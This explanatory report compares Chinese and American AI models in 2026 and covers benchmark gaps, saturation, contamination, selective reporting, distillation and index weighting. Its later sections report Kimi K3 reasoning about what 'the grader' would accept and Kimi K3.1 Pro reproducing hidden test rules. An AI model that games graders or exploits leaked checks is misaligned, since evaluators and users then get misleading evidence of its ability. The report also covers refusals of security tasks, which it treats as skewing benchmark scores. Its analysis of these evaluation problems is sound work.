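CAISI's estimate of the general gap fell from eight months in May to six in July, but this doesn't establish that the gap shrank, because CAISI changed both its benchmark suite and the model it tested. The 15 July benchmarks include none for abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, and they include the new ExploitBench.

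GLM-5.2's individual results look much like DeepSeek's. It outscored Mythos Preview on one of the three mathematics tests, by 97.8% to 95.0%, and trailed it slightly on the other two. CAISI ran these tests with a short prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Without it, scores were 5% to 10% lower, which is a larger difference than the one between the two models.

The gaps were wider on other benchmarks. Mythos Preview led 83.0% to 74.5% on FrontierScience and 89.6% to 75.3% on SWE-Bench Verified. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, below the 60% that Opus 4.6 scored in CAISI's May evaluation, though Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's capability as roughly between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

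### Why PortBench carries weight

In PortBench, a model must rewrite a command-line program (one that people run by typing instructions) in another programming language without changing how it behaves. CAISI then runs hidden checks on the new version. To pass, the model has to understand the whole program and reproduce its behaviour in many situations, including ones that the task description may not mention.

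Hiding the checks matters because a model that can see them can write code that passes them and does little else. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), a separate benchmark for rewriting software, avoids this problem in a similar way. It tests each program by what it does when someone uses it. A command-line program should give the same output for the same input whatever programming language it is written in, so testers can use one set of checks for the original and the new version.

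PortBench also separates the models by far more than chance would. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% with a standard error of 4.5 points, and Mythos Preview scored 80.1% with a standard error of 2.5. A standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if CAISI drew a different sample of tasks. For two independent scores, the standard error of the difference is

√(4.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 5.1 points

The 38.4-point gap is about seven and a half times this figure. On GPQA Diamond, the same two models differed by 1.5 points with a standard error of 2.7, so the difference is too small to establish which is better.

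China's two best models scored about the same on PortBench as GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap model from OpenAI. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 44% and GLM-5.2 about 42%, while GPT-5.4 mini had scored 41% in May. PortBench is still a narrow test, and its results depend on a token limit. CAISI allowed one million "weighted" tokens per task, counting output tokens in full and input tokens at a much lower rate. A model that needs a lot of text to reach a good answer may run out of tokens first.

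### Unfamiliar puzzles and hard mathematics

The ARC Prize Foundation, which created ARC-AGI-2, publishes its own scores, so outsiders can compare them with CAISI's. It also runs a harder successor, ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must explore an unfamiliar interactive environment and work out what to do. ARC Prize calls the test set "semi-private" because it does not publish the tasks but sends them through outside companies' services to test their models. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

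| Date (2026) | Model | Country | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | US | 89.2% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | US | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | China | 60.4% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | US | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 26 August | GLM-5.3-Flash | China | 65.8% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | US | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 78.1% | 5.8% |
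| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | US | 95.8% | 100% |

In July, Kimi K3 scored 32 points below GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-2, almost exactly the gap CAISI had found between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. By October, an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had reached 78.1%, well below Claude Fable 5's score from more than four months earlier. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which is much smaller than the company's flagship, scored 42.4% in August.

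The gap on ARC-AGI-3 is very large in points but much smaller in time. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% six weeks after GPT-6 had nearly completed the benchmark. But GPT-5.6 had scored only 7.8% in July, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 in the spring. DeepSeek's result falls between these two, which places it roughly three to six months behind. American models went from almost zero to a nearly full score within half a year, so a model a few months behind them could score anywhere on the scale.

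These comparisons may somewhat understate China's capability. DeepSeek's Flash models are its lighter line, and ARC Prize lists no score for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese model of late 2026. Scores also depend on how long a model is allowed to reason. In ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026), one model scored 46.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at its lowest reasoning setting and 61.4% at its highest.

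The gap is also large on hard mathematics, even though the models nearly tie on competition problems. Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, has 48 research-level problems. AIgazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks* reported that, in Epoch's early-2026 results, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the only Chinese open-weight model to solve any of them, and it solved one. By July, Kimi K3 was solving about 39%, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. But some models from OpenAI and Anthropic were scoring close to 90% by then.

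OpenAI funded FrontierMath, which raises the suspicion that its models have an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, while Epoch holds back the other 20. But five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved in Epoch's test were among the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. OpenAI's access also cannot explain why Anthropic's models did so well.

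The Decoder compared the FrontierMath result with Arena's test of front-end coding, where Kimi K3 ranked first with 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631. Under the Elo formula, a 48-point lead means winning about 57% of the votes between the two. That lead was modest, and much smaller than Kimi K3's deficit in mathematics.

### How long a task can a model complete?

Most of these benchmarks consist of short problems, but much real work takes hours. METR, a research organization that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures performance on longer tasks with a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it has a predicted 50% chance of completing. Task length is how long a human expert takes to do the task.

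METR first estimates how long experts need for each task, mostly by paying people to do it. It then runs the model on every task several times and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. For a model with a one-hour horizon and b = 1, it gives 80% on 15-minute tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks.

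On this measure too, Chinese models were well behind in 2025. In a preliminary evaluation, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024. In November it estimated that Kimi K2 Thinking had a 50% horizon of about 58 minutes, close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about eight months earlier. GPT-5, released three months before Kimi K2 Thinking, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes.

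Some of that gap may come from how METR has to test open-weight models. Its tasks are private, so it needs an outside company that will run the model without keeping any data. If that company set the model up poorly, the score would be lower. CAISI avoids this risk by running Chinese models on servers it controls.

METR's measurements are of little use for estimating the gap in late 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of 228 tasks, but the new series has no Chinese models, according to *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, a LessWrong post. Measuring the American side is also a problem, because only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. It added that warning in May, together with a result for an early version of Mythos Preview.

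The LessWrong post also uses METR's older data to express the gap as the number of attempts a Chinese model needs to match one attempt by the American leader. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds 29% of the time therefore reaches about 50% with two attempts. For most pairs of models in the post, two attempts were enough. Since Chinese models are often cheap to run, the gap looks easy to close by paying for more attempts.

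That conclusion depends on the attempts being independent, and METR's data suggest they are not. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. A second attempt helps only with the mixed third. If Chinese models behave similarly, many of their failures would remain no matter how many times they retried. Someone would also have to work out which attempt had succeeded.

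### Professional work in late 2026

Some newer tests are closer to office work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmarks give a model long assignments in finance, healthcare and tax, with client files to search and problems the client may not have noticed. The tax test has 50 assignments spread over 1,789 files. Surge AI also runs sudo L7, which tests the judgement of a senior software engineer, and GDP.xlsx, which tests work in spreadsheets. The best results from each country are below.

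| Test | Best Chinese model | Score | Best American model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAYJOB: Finance | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 17.0% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.5% |
| DAYJOB: Healthcare | Hy4 Preview | 6.4% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.3% |
| DAYJOB: Tax | Hy4 Preview | 1.6% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.8% |
| sudo L7 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.8 Max | 16.7% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.6% |
| GDP.xlsx | GLM 5.3 | 21.4% | Gemini 4 Argon | 38.3% |

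The best American model scored at least two and a half times as high as the best Chinese model on every test except the spreadsheets. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did slightly worse than the best Chinese models, with 12.5% in finance, 6% in healthcare and 1.2% in tax. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 8.8%, 4.8% and zero on the same three tests. Surge AI lists Kimi K3.1 Pro only for finance and sudo L7, so the other rows may understate what China's best model can do.

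These ratios exaggerate the difference in the quality of the work. In the tax test, a model passes only if it satisfies at least 95% of the grading criteria, so one that satisfies 90% gets no credit. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore multiply the score. Surge AI also sells training data to AI developers, so its customers may have trained on similar assignments.

Older American models on the same lists give a better idea of the lag. In finance, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from October, scored slightly below Claude Fable 5, from June, which scored 18.3%. That gap of about four months is a little longer than the 93 days that EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported from an index of many benchmarks.

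The gap also depends on which American company's models are compared. On sudo L7, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max scored slightly higher than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. On the spreadsheet test, GLM 5.3 came within two points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's models account for most of the American lead in the table.

The gap is much smaller on everyday questions. For its Antidote leaderboard, Surge AI has doctors, lawyers and engineers check models' answers in detail, and it reports the results on an Elo scale. Kimi K3 scored 1077 and Claude Fable 5, the leader, scored 1099. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap, and Kimi K3 ranked above both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The two countries' models were nearly equivalent for someone who mainly wants good answers to ordinary questions. The American models were clearly better at preparing a client's accounts unaided, though neither country's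 models were reliable at it.

### Can the US government judge its rival fairly?

CAISI is part of NIST, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in the success of American companies. In NIST's 2025 announcement of an earlier DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". Such language is a good reason to examine CAISI's methods, but it doesn't show that the scores are wrong.

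CAISI took several steps that make deliberate bias harder. It fixed its suite in advance and used the settings the Chinese developers recommend. To check that it had installed the models correctly, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond and Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test. It also published results that favour China. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them.

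The reproduced scores are only partly reassuring, because both tests consist of questions that a model answers in one go. Two of the three largest gaps in May came from PortBench and CTF-Archive, where a model works through many steps with tools. A fault in the software that runs those longer tasks would not show up on GPQA Diamond. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget. The difference affects models from both countries, but not necessarily equally.

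Critics can also object that CAISI's result relies on tests that outsiders cannot inspect. Outside cybersecurity, DeepSeek V4 Pro was never more than seven points behind GPT-5.5 on a public benchmark. The two large gaps were on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which are both held out. Publishing these tests would destroy much of their value, because secrecy protects them from contamination. ARC Prize's own scores on ARC-AGI-2 also show a wide gap, but PortBench has no second tester. In May CAISI promised a detailed description of PortBench, which would help, but it would help more if an independent group ran the same private tasks.

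CAISI's choice of domains affects the size of the gap even more. In May it gave each of its five domains equal weight. GPT-5.5's average lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro was 39 points in cybersecurity, 33 in abstract reasoning, about 20 in software, between five and six in natural sciences, and two in mathematics. The average of all five is 20 points, but it would fall to about nine without cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. The gap in CAISI's ratings would not shrink in the same proportion, because CAISI calculates them from odds, not these averages. Committing to a suite in advance does not remove this problem, because a tester can know beforehand which domains favour its own side. CAISI also left out everyday questions and writing, where Surge AI found Chinese models much closer.

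Other groups' results are therefore the best check on CAISI. Britain's AISI agreed with it about GLM-5.2's cyber ability, and the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together, but UK AISI / CAISI covered only cybersecurity. On general ability, the estimates come from people outside government:

- AIgazine reported a gap of about seven months from Epoch AI's data in early 2026.
- Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate of about four months by Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser.
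- The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged that model to be at least four months behind and most likely six. He suspected that its benchmark results flattered its practical performance, and noted that Moonshot had run them at maximum effort, typically using far more tokens than the American models did in similar tests.
- scaling01, who put Kimi K3 about five months behind, found that it beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot had chosen itself.

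CAISI's estimate of six months for GLM-5.2 is within this range, and its estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is just above it. The comparison is rough because the groups tested different models at different times. But if national loyalty influenced CAISI's estimates, it probably added a month or two to a gap that independent testers also found.

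## Why do models tie on some tests and trail on others?

In CAISI's May evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest but scored 39 points lower on a set of security puzzles. The contest may be too easy to separate the models, or DeepSeek may have trained on its problems. Such a pattern can also arise when a developer publishes only the tests that suit its model, teaches the model a skill by training it on a rival's answers, or puts most of its effort into one skill. A customer benefits from any skill the model really has, wherever it came from, but not from a tie it achieved by memorising the test.

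### Tests that are too easy or too hard

If two models are 400 Elo points apart, the stronger one has ten times the weaker one's odds of solving any given task, but each model's chance of success depends on the task.

| Task | Weaker model | Stronger model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.2% (odds of 20 to 1) | 99.5% (200 to 1) | 4.3 points |
| Middling | 24% (about 1 to 3) | 76% (about 3 to 1) | 52 points |
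| Very hard | 0.1% (about 1 to 1,000) | 1% (about 1 to 100) | 0.9 points |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but the models would nearly tie on a test made up of only easy tasks or only very hard ones.

Chance makes the problem worse. On a test of 30 easy tasks, it typically moves the difference between the two models' scores by about four points, which is as large as the difference itself. On 30 medium-difficulty tasks, it moves the difference by about 11 points, which is small compared with the gap of 52. On 30 very hard tasks, the models would tie at zero about 72% of the time.

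A test is saturated when the best models all score near the maximum. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measured saturation by comparing the spread of the top scores with the uncertainty in them. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the top models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, a spread of one point, with an uncertainty of about 3.4 points. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, the spread was 3.9 points, about half the uncertainty. According to a summary of the study in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly or very highly saturated. Saturation was only a little less common among newer tests, at 42.9% for those under two years old and 54.5% for those over five.

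The same thing can distort comparisons with other countries. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found that Indian models did best on MATH-500 and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report scores on either. So India's best results are on tests that can no longer measure how far ahead the leading models are.

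Saturation explains some of DeepSeek's near-ties but not others. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by six points on GPQA Diamond, where its odds of a right answer are about 2.7 times DeepSeek's. It leads by five points on FrontierScience, but its odds there are only 1.3 times DeepSeek's. Both models failed at least a fifth of the FrontierScience problems, so a larger gap was possible. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the gap was larger, GPT-5.5's odds were about 4.4 times DeepSeek's. A test with middling average scores can still be saturated if it mixes tasks that every strong model solves with tasks that none can, as Semgrep's bug-finding test did.

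One way to check for saturation is to give the models harder tasks of a similar kind. In Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, Kimi K3 scored 93.5% on GPQA Diamond and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.1%. On CritPt, which consists of research-level physics problems, the scores were 23.4% and 32.3%. Research physics isn't quite the same skill as answering multiple-choice science questions, but the wider gap is what we would expect if GPQA Diamond is saturated.

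### Memorised and rehearsed tests

Many benchmarks are on the internet, so their questions and answers can end up in the huge amounts of internet text that developers train models on, even if nobody intended it. Developers can also train a model for a particular test without using its questions, for instance by writing similar ones or by having the model practise the answer format. In both cases, the model's score rises by more than its ability does.

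Fresh tests can expose both practices. Researchers write new tasks of similar difficulty, or alter the old ones, and measure how far each model's score falls. The new tasks may turn out slightly harder, so a fall is stronger evidence when some models drop much further than others.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports such a comparison, repeating earlier work by Lo and Lo. It took 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a test in which a model adds features to software, and changed their requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both models are Chinese, and Lo and Lo had found sharp falls in many agents. Without American scores from the same run, nobody can tell how much of the 13- to 16-point drop affects the gap between the countries.

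The researchers also looked for signs that a model already knew a test's hidden rules. Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades coding agents with checks they cannot see. One task is to harmonise a tune in the style of a Bach chorale, and the instructions don't include limits on how high or low each voice may go. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges used in the hidden checks.

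Kimi K3.1 Pro listed at least one apparent hidden rule on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with six for Kimi K3. During ordinary attempts, it did so on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one for Kimi K3. An automatic judge made these counts, and a knowledgeable model might guess some of the rules. But in Schaeffer and Räuker's original experiment, the model kept applying a hidden rule even after they edited the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain as a good guess.

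Judging by the comparison with Kimi K3, the hidden rules probably entered during post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model's skills. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newer model as Kimi K3 with more post-training.

Moonshot had advertised Kimi K3.1 Pro's result on this test, 65.7% against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Nine of the 63 tasks make up about 14% of the total. If Kimi K3.1 Pro passed all nine only because it had memorised a rule, its score without that help would be about 51%, behind both American models. If it would have passed them anyway, its score would not change. The replication tested only the two Kimi models, so it also can't show whether the American scores depend less on memorised rules.

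*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found even clearer evidence in base models, which have not yet had post-training. After answering one test question, some of these models wrote out the next ones in order, with answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding test HumanEval with their official solutions, including a spelling mistake in one case.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, giving no credit for any question it had recited.

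| Base model | Developer | Original average | Without recited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | Baidu | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | Xiaomi | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | Tencent | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | DeepSeek | 78.0 | 76.5 |

Baidu's model went from first to last. The correction can understate a model's ability, because the model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorised. It can also overstate that ability, because a model can have seen a question without reciting it. Even so, the differences among the four Chinese developers are large. DeepSeek's model recited none of the questions in the larger set from which GPQA Diamond is drawn, so the near-tie between DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American models on that test doesn't appear to come from recitation, although the researchers probed a smaller DeepSeek model.

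American models have the same problem. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy (2026) audited six older models, three American and three Chinese. Reddy judged 13.8% of sampled MMLU questions to be contaminated and estimated that this raised scores by three to five points, depending on the subject.

A gain of that size could easily turn a small gap into a tie, but it could not explain the whole pattern in CAISI's results. If contamination had raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by five points more than GPT-5.5's on every public test, the true gaps on the six near-tied tests would be between five and 12 points, still far below the 33 to 39 points on the other three. The widest gap was on CTF-Archive, whose puzzles CAISI took from a university's training platform, so a test doesn't have to be secret to show a large gap.

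Training towards tests may also change how a model approaches tasks. LatchBio, a biology software company, read 2,544 records of Kimi K3 attempting the company's biology tests. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that the model referred to the evaluation in about 61% of them, for instance by reasoning about what "the grader" would accept. The figure was 28% for Claude Sonnet 5 and between 10% and 14% for the GPT-5.6 models. In another experiment, the company removed every mention of grading from some tasks, and Kimi K3 still referred to grading in 29% of attempts.

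This habit didn't help Kimi K3 on LatchBio's own tests, where it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than the models Kimi K3 rivalled at coding. Attempts that mentioned the evaluation tended to score lower and used about four times as much text. However, LatchBio found these mentions by searching for keywords, and acknowledged that other models may be just as aware of being tested without writing it down.

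### Which tests a developer reports

A developer can also make its model look better without changing the model. According to *GardenBench* (2026), companies usually publish the results that show their models' strengths and leave out the weaker ones. American companies do this too, and have sometimes gone further. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the company's results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

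DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag was about six months shorter on the tests in DeepSeek's own report than on CAISI's suite. DeepSeek's report left out ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive, the three tests with the widest gaps.

This doesn't prove that DeepSeek hid bad results. PortBench is private, so DeepSeek could not have run it, and CAISI built its own version of CTF-Archive. CAISI's chart of the missing tests is also selective. It shows only tests on which DeepSeek lagged, though CAISI published the near-ties elsewhere in the same evaluation.

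The 35 results listed in Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), show how the choice of tests affects a count of wins. They break down as follows.

| Kind of test | Number | Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 | Beat GPT-5.6 Sol | Beat Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Agentic | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Vision | 12 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
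| All | 35 | 30 | 19 | 12 |

Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on every coding and vision test but on only one of the three tests of knowledge and reasoning. If Moonshot had instead reported 12 knowledge tests and three vision tests, and Kimi K3 had won the same share of each, it would have beaten Opus 4.8 on 24 tests rather than 30. Three knowledge tests are too few for a reliable estimate, but the headline count clearly depends on the mix of tests. The list also had no tests of long documents and no serious mathematics, as scaling01 pointed out.

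None of the 35 tests was specifically about cybersecurity, though Moonshot AI says one of its in-house coding tests includes some security tasks. American models sometimes refuse such tasks. On that test, Claude Fable 5 refused one of the 80 tasks and passed 13 others to a fallback model. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 by 42% to 35%, but Fable 5 passed 35% of the tasks to a fallback model. Some of Kimi K3's 12 wins over Fable 5 may therefore be due more to Anthropic's safety filters than to a difference in ability.

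Moonshot AI said openly that Kimi K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and Kimi K3 lost most of the comparisons with Fable 5 that the company chose to publish. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reports that the model came first on only about seven tests. Readers, not Moonshot, turned a list of strengths into a claim about general ability.

There is also evidence that selective reporting matters less than critics suppose. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' abilities from nine benchmarks that major developers had reported and again from ten that they had not, and found no statistically significant difference. But 19 benchmarks may be too few to detect a modest effect, and the study counted a benchmark as reported if any one of eight developers had published a score on it. Moonshot and Z.ai were not among the eight. The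 finding is a good reason not to assume that all published scores are inflated, but it is weak evidence about the Chinese models of 2026.

An outside tester can distinguish selection from contamination by writing new tasks of the same kind as those in the developer's chosen tests. If the developer picked the tests its model does best on, the scores should hold up on the new tasks, and the weaknesses should appear in other subjects. If the model has memorised the tests, its scores should fall on the new tasks.

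### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. American companies accuse Chinese ones of doing it with American models without permission.

Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation to a US House committee. According to Just Security, OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

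Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses and other technical records, and in some cases through other companies that had seen the same activity. Outsiders can't check this from the announcement. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and used the announcement to argue for restricting chip exports to China. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

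If the accusations are true, distillation could explain why models tie on some skills and trail on others, because the copying was selective. Anthropic said that Moonshot targeted Claude's abilities in coding, tool use, operating computers and vision. Of the 35 results Moonshot later published for Kimi K3, 32 were in coding, agentic work or vision. The match is suggestive, but Moonshot would have had good reason to work on these skills and advertise them anyway, because customers pay for them.

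Research on whether distilled skills stay narrow is mixed:

- *Probing to Refine* (2026) found that models' difficulty in applying what they have learned to new kinds of problem is "amplified in distilled LLMs". A distilled model may solve a problem in one direction and fail when the same problem is reversed.
- *MIND* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which models trained only to imitate picked up accidental links between questions and answers, and then did worse on unfamiliar tasks.
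- In *ReJump* (2025), distillation could make a model worse than its original version on MATH-500 but better on a number puzzle that rewards trying many possibilities.
- *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 that showed some ability to solve new types of problem. One of them also did better at mathematics than a model of the same size that had learned by trial and error.

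On balance, this research suggests that copied skills transfer less well than skills a model learns in other ways. But the research concerns small models, and the same limits may not apply to Kimi K3. The largest model in the R1 series had 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3, and Moonshot also gave Kimi K3 a great deal of training of its own.

A better way to judge distillation is to look at what the stronger model refuses to produce. As The Decoder suggested, Anthropic's blocks on exploit requests might explain Kimi K3's weakness in cybersecurity, but they can't explain why it also trailed on ARC-AGI-2 and research mathematics, since American companies don't block puzzles or mathematics.

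GLM-5.2 is also hard to explain by distillation. It had the same mix of near-ties and wide gaps as DeepSeek V4 Pro, yet Anthropic did not name its developer, Z.ai, in February, though Z.ai may have escaped notice. thezvi concluded that distillation was clearly part of Kimi K3's success but nowhere near all of it. scaling01 pointed out that catching up is easier than leading because the leaders have already shown what works.

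### Real strength in one skill

Models sometimes tie on a test because they are about equally good at the skill it measures. For example, Kimi K3 is probably among the best models at writing kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on AI chips. Its developer, Moonshot AI, gave several models up to 24 hours to speed up four kernel tasks on two kinds of chip. Kimi K3 was competitive with Claude Fable 5 and well ahead of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot ran this test itself, but scaling01, who was sceptical of the company's broader claims, also placed Kimi K3 alongside Fable 5 on the public benchmark KernelBench.

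Moonshot had a strong reason to develop this skill, because it was short of computing capacity and a faster kernel gets more work out of the same chips. Late in the project, an early version of Kimi K3 did most of the team's kernel work. A memorised answer is of limited use in kernel work, since the new program has to run correctly and measurably faster.

If a model ties with the leaders because it is specialised, its score should hold up on fresh tasks in its strong subject, unlike a memorised score. It should also stay level with the leaders on harder tasks in that subject, unlike a model that tied only because the test was saturated, and fall behind in neighbouring subjects. GLM-5.2's bug-finding partly fits this pattern. Its performance held up in Semgrep's renaming test and carried over poorly to another kind of bug, but newer American models soon pulled well ahead on the original kind.

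A developer can also specialise in many subjects at once. Moonshot AI says it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, across "hundreds of downstream domains". With enough domains, narrow strengths start to look like general ability on most published tests. The difference would show mainly on tasks unlike any in the model's training, which ARC-AGI-2 is designed to provide.

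A developer may also weaken a model in one subject deliberately. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits, then reduced it before releasing the weights. A low score on an exploit test therefore understates what Moonshot could have built, much as scores lowered by Fable 5's refusals understate what Anthropic has built.

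## How do indexes combine many tests into one number?

Kimi K3 rivalled the leading American models at coding but trailed them at research mathematics, so its overall rank depends on how much each subject counts. Each index uses a fixed rule to combine results into one number. Artificial Analysis averages test scores using its own chosen weights, and Arena turns users' votes into ratings. CAISI and Epoch AI estimate the single level of ability that best explains all of a model's results.

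### Weighted averages

Suppose model A scores 80 on cyber tests and 50 on general tasks, while model B scores 70 on both. An index that gives cyber 80% of the weight puts A ahead:

A: 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 50 = 74

B: 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 70 = 70

With equal weights, B leads by 70 to 65, though neither model has changed. A leads whenever cyber carries more than two-thirds of the weight. The models themselves don't determine what the weights should be, so a company buying a security tool and a ministry comparing two countries could reasonably choose different ones.

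The same arithmetic can show that a ranking would hold under most reasonable weights. In CAISI's May results, DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 in only two of the five domains, mathematics and natural sciences, and only narrowly. For DeepSeek to lead on a weighted arithmetic average, mathematics would need nearly 80% of the weight, with the rest split evenly among the other four domains, and hardly anyone would choose those weights.

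The best-known weighted average is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests for version 5.0.1, introduced in November 2026. The tests are grouped into four categories, and each category makes up 25% of the score.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Tasks from long business projects with many files | 15% |
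| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Automate work across several business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change open-source software well enough for its maintainer to accept | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks by typing commands to a computer | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | The same, for scientific work | 15% |
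| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions (10%) without making up answers (5%) | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 hard questions of knowledge and reasoning | 10% |

A ten-point gain on FrontierCode raises a model's total by 1.5 points, and the same gain on GDP.pdf raises it by half a point. A test's effect on the gap between two models also depends on how far apart their scores on that test are. A two-point difference on a test with 15% of the weight adds 0.3 points to the gap, while a 30-point difference on a test with 10% adds three. None of the nine tests is devoted to cybersecurity, so skill at finding bugs or writing exploits has little effect on the total.

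AA-Briefcase results are Elo ratings rather than percentages, so Artificial Analysis converts them by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Anything below zero counts as 0%, and anything above one counts as 100%. A 100-point Elo lead therefore adds five percentage points on that test and 0.75 points on the index.

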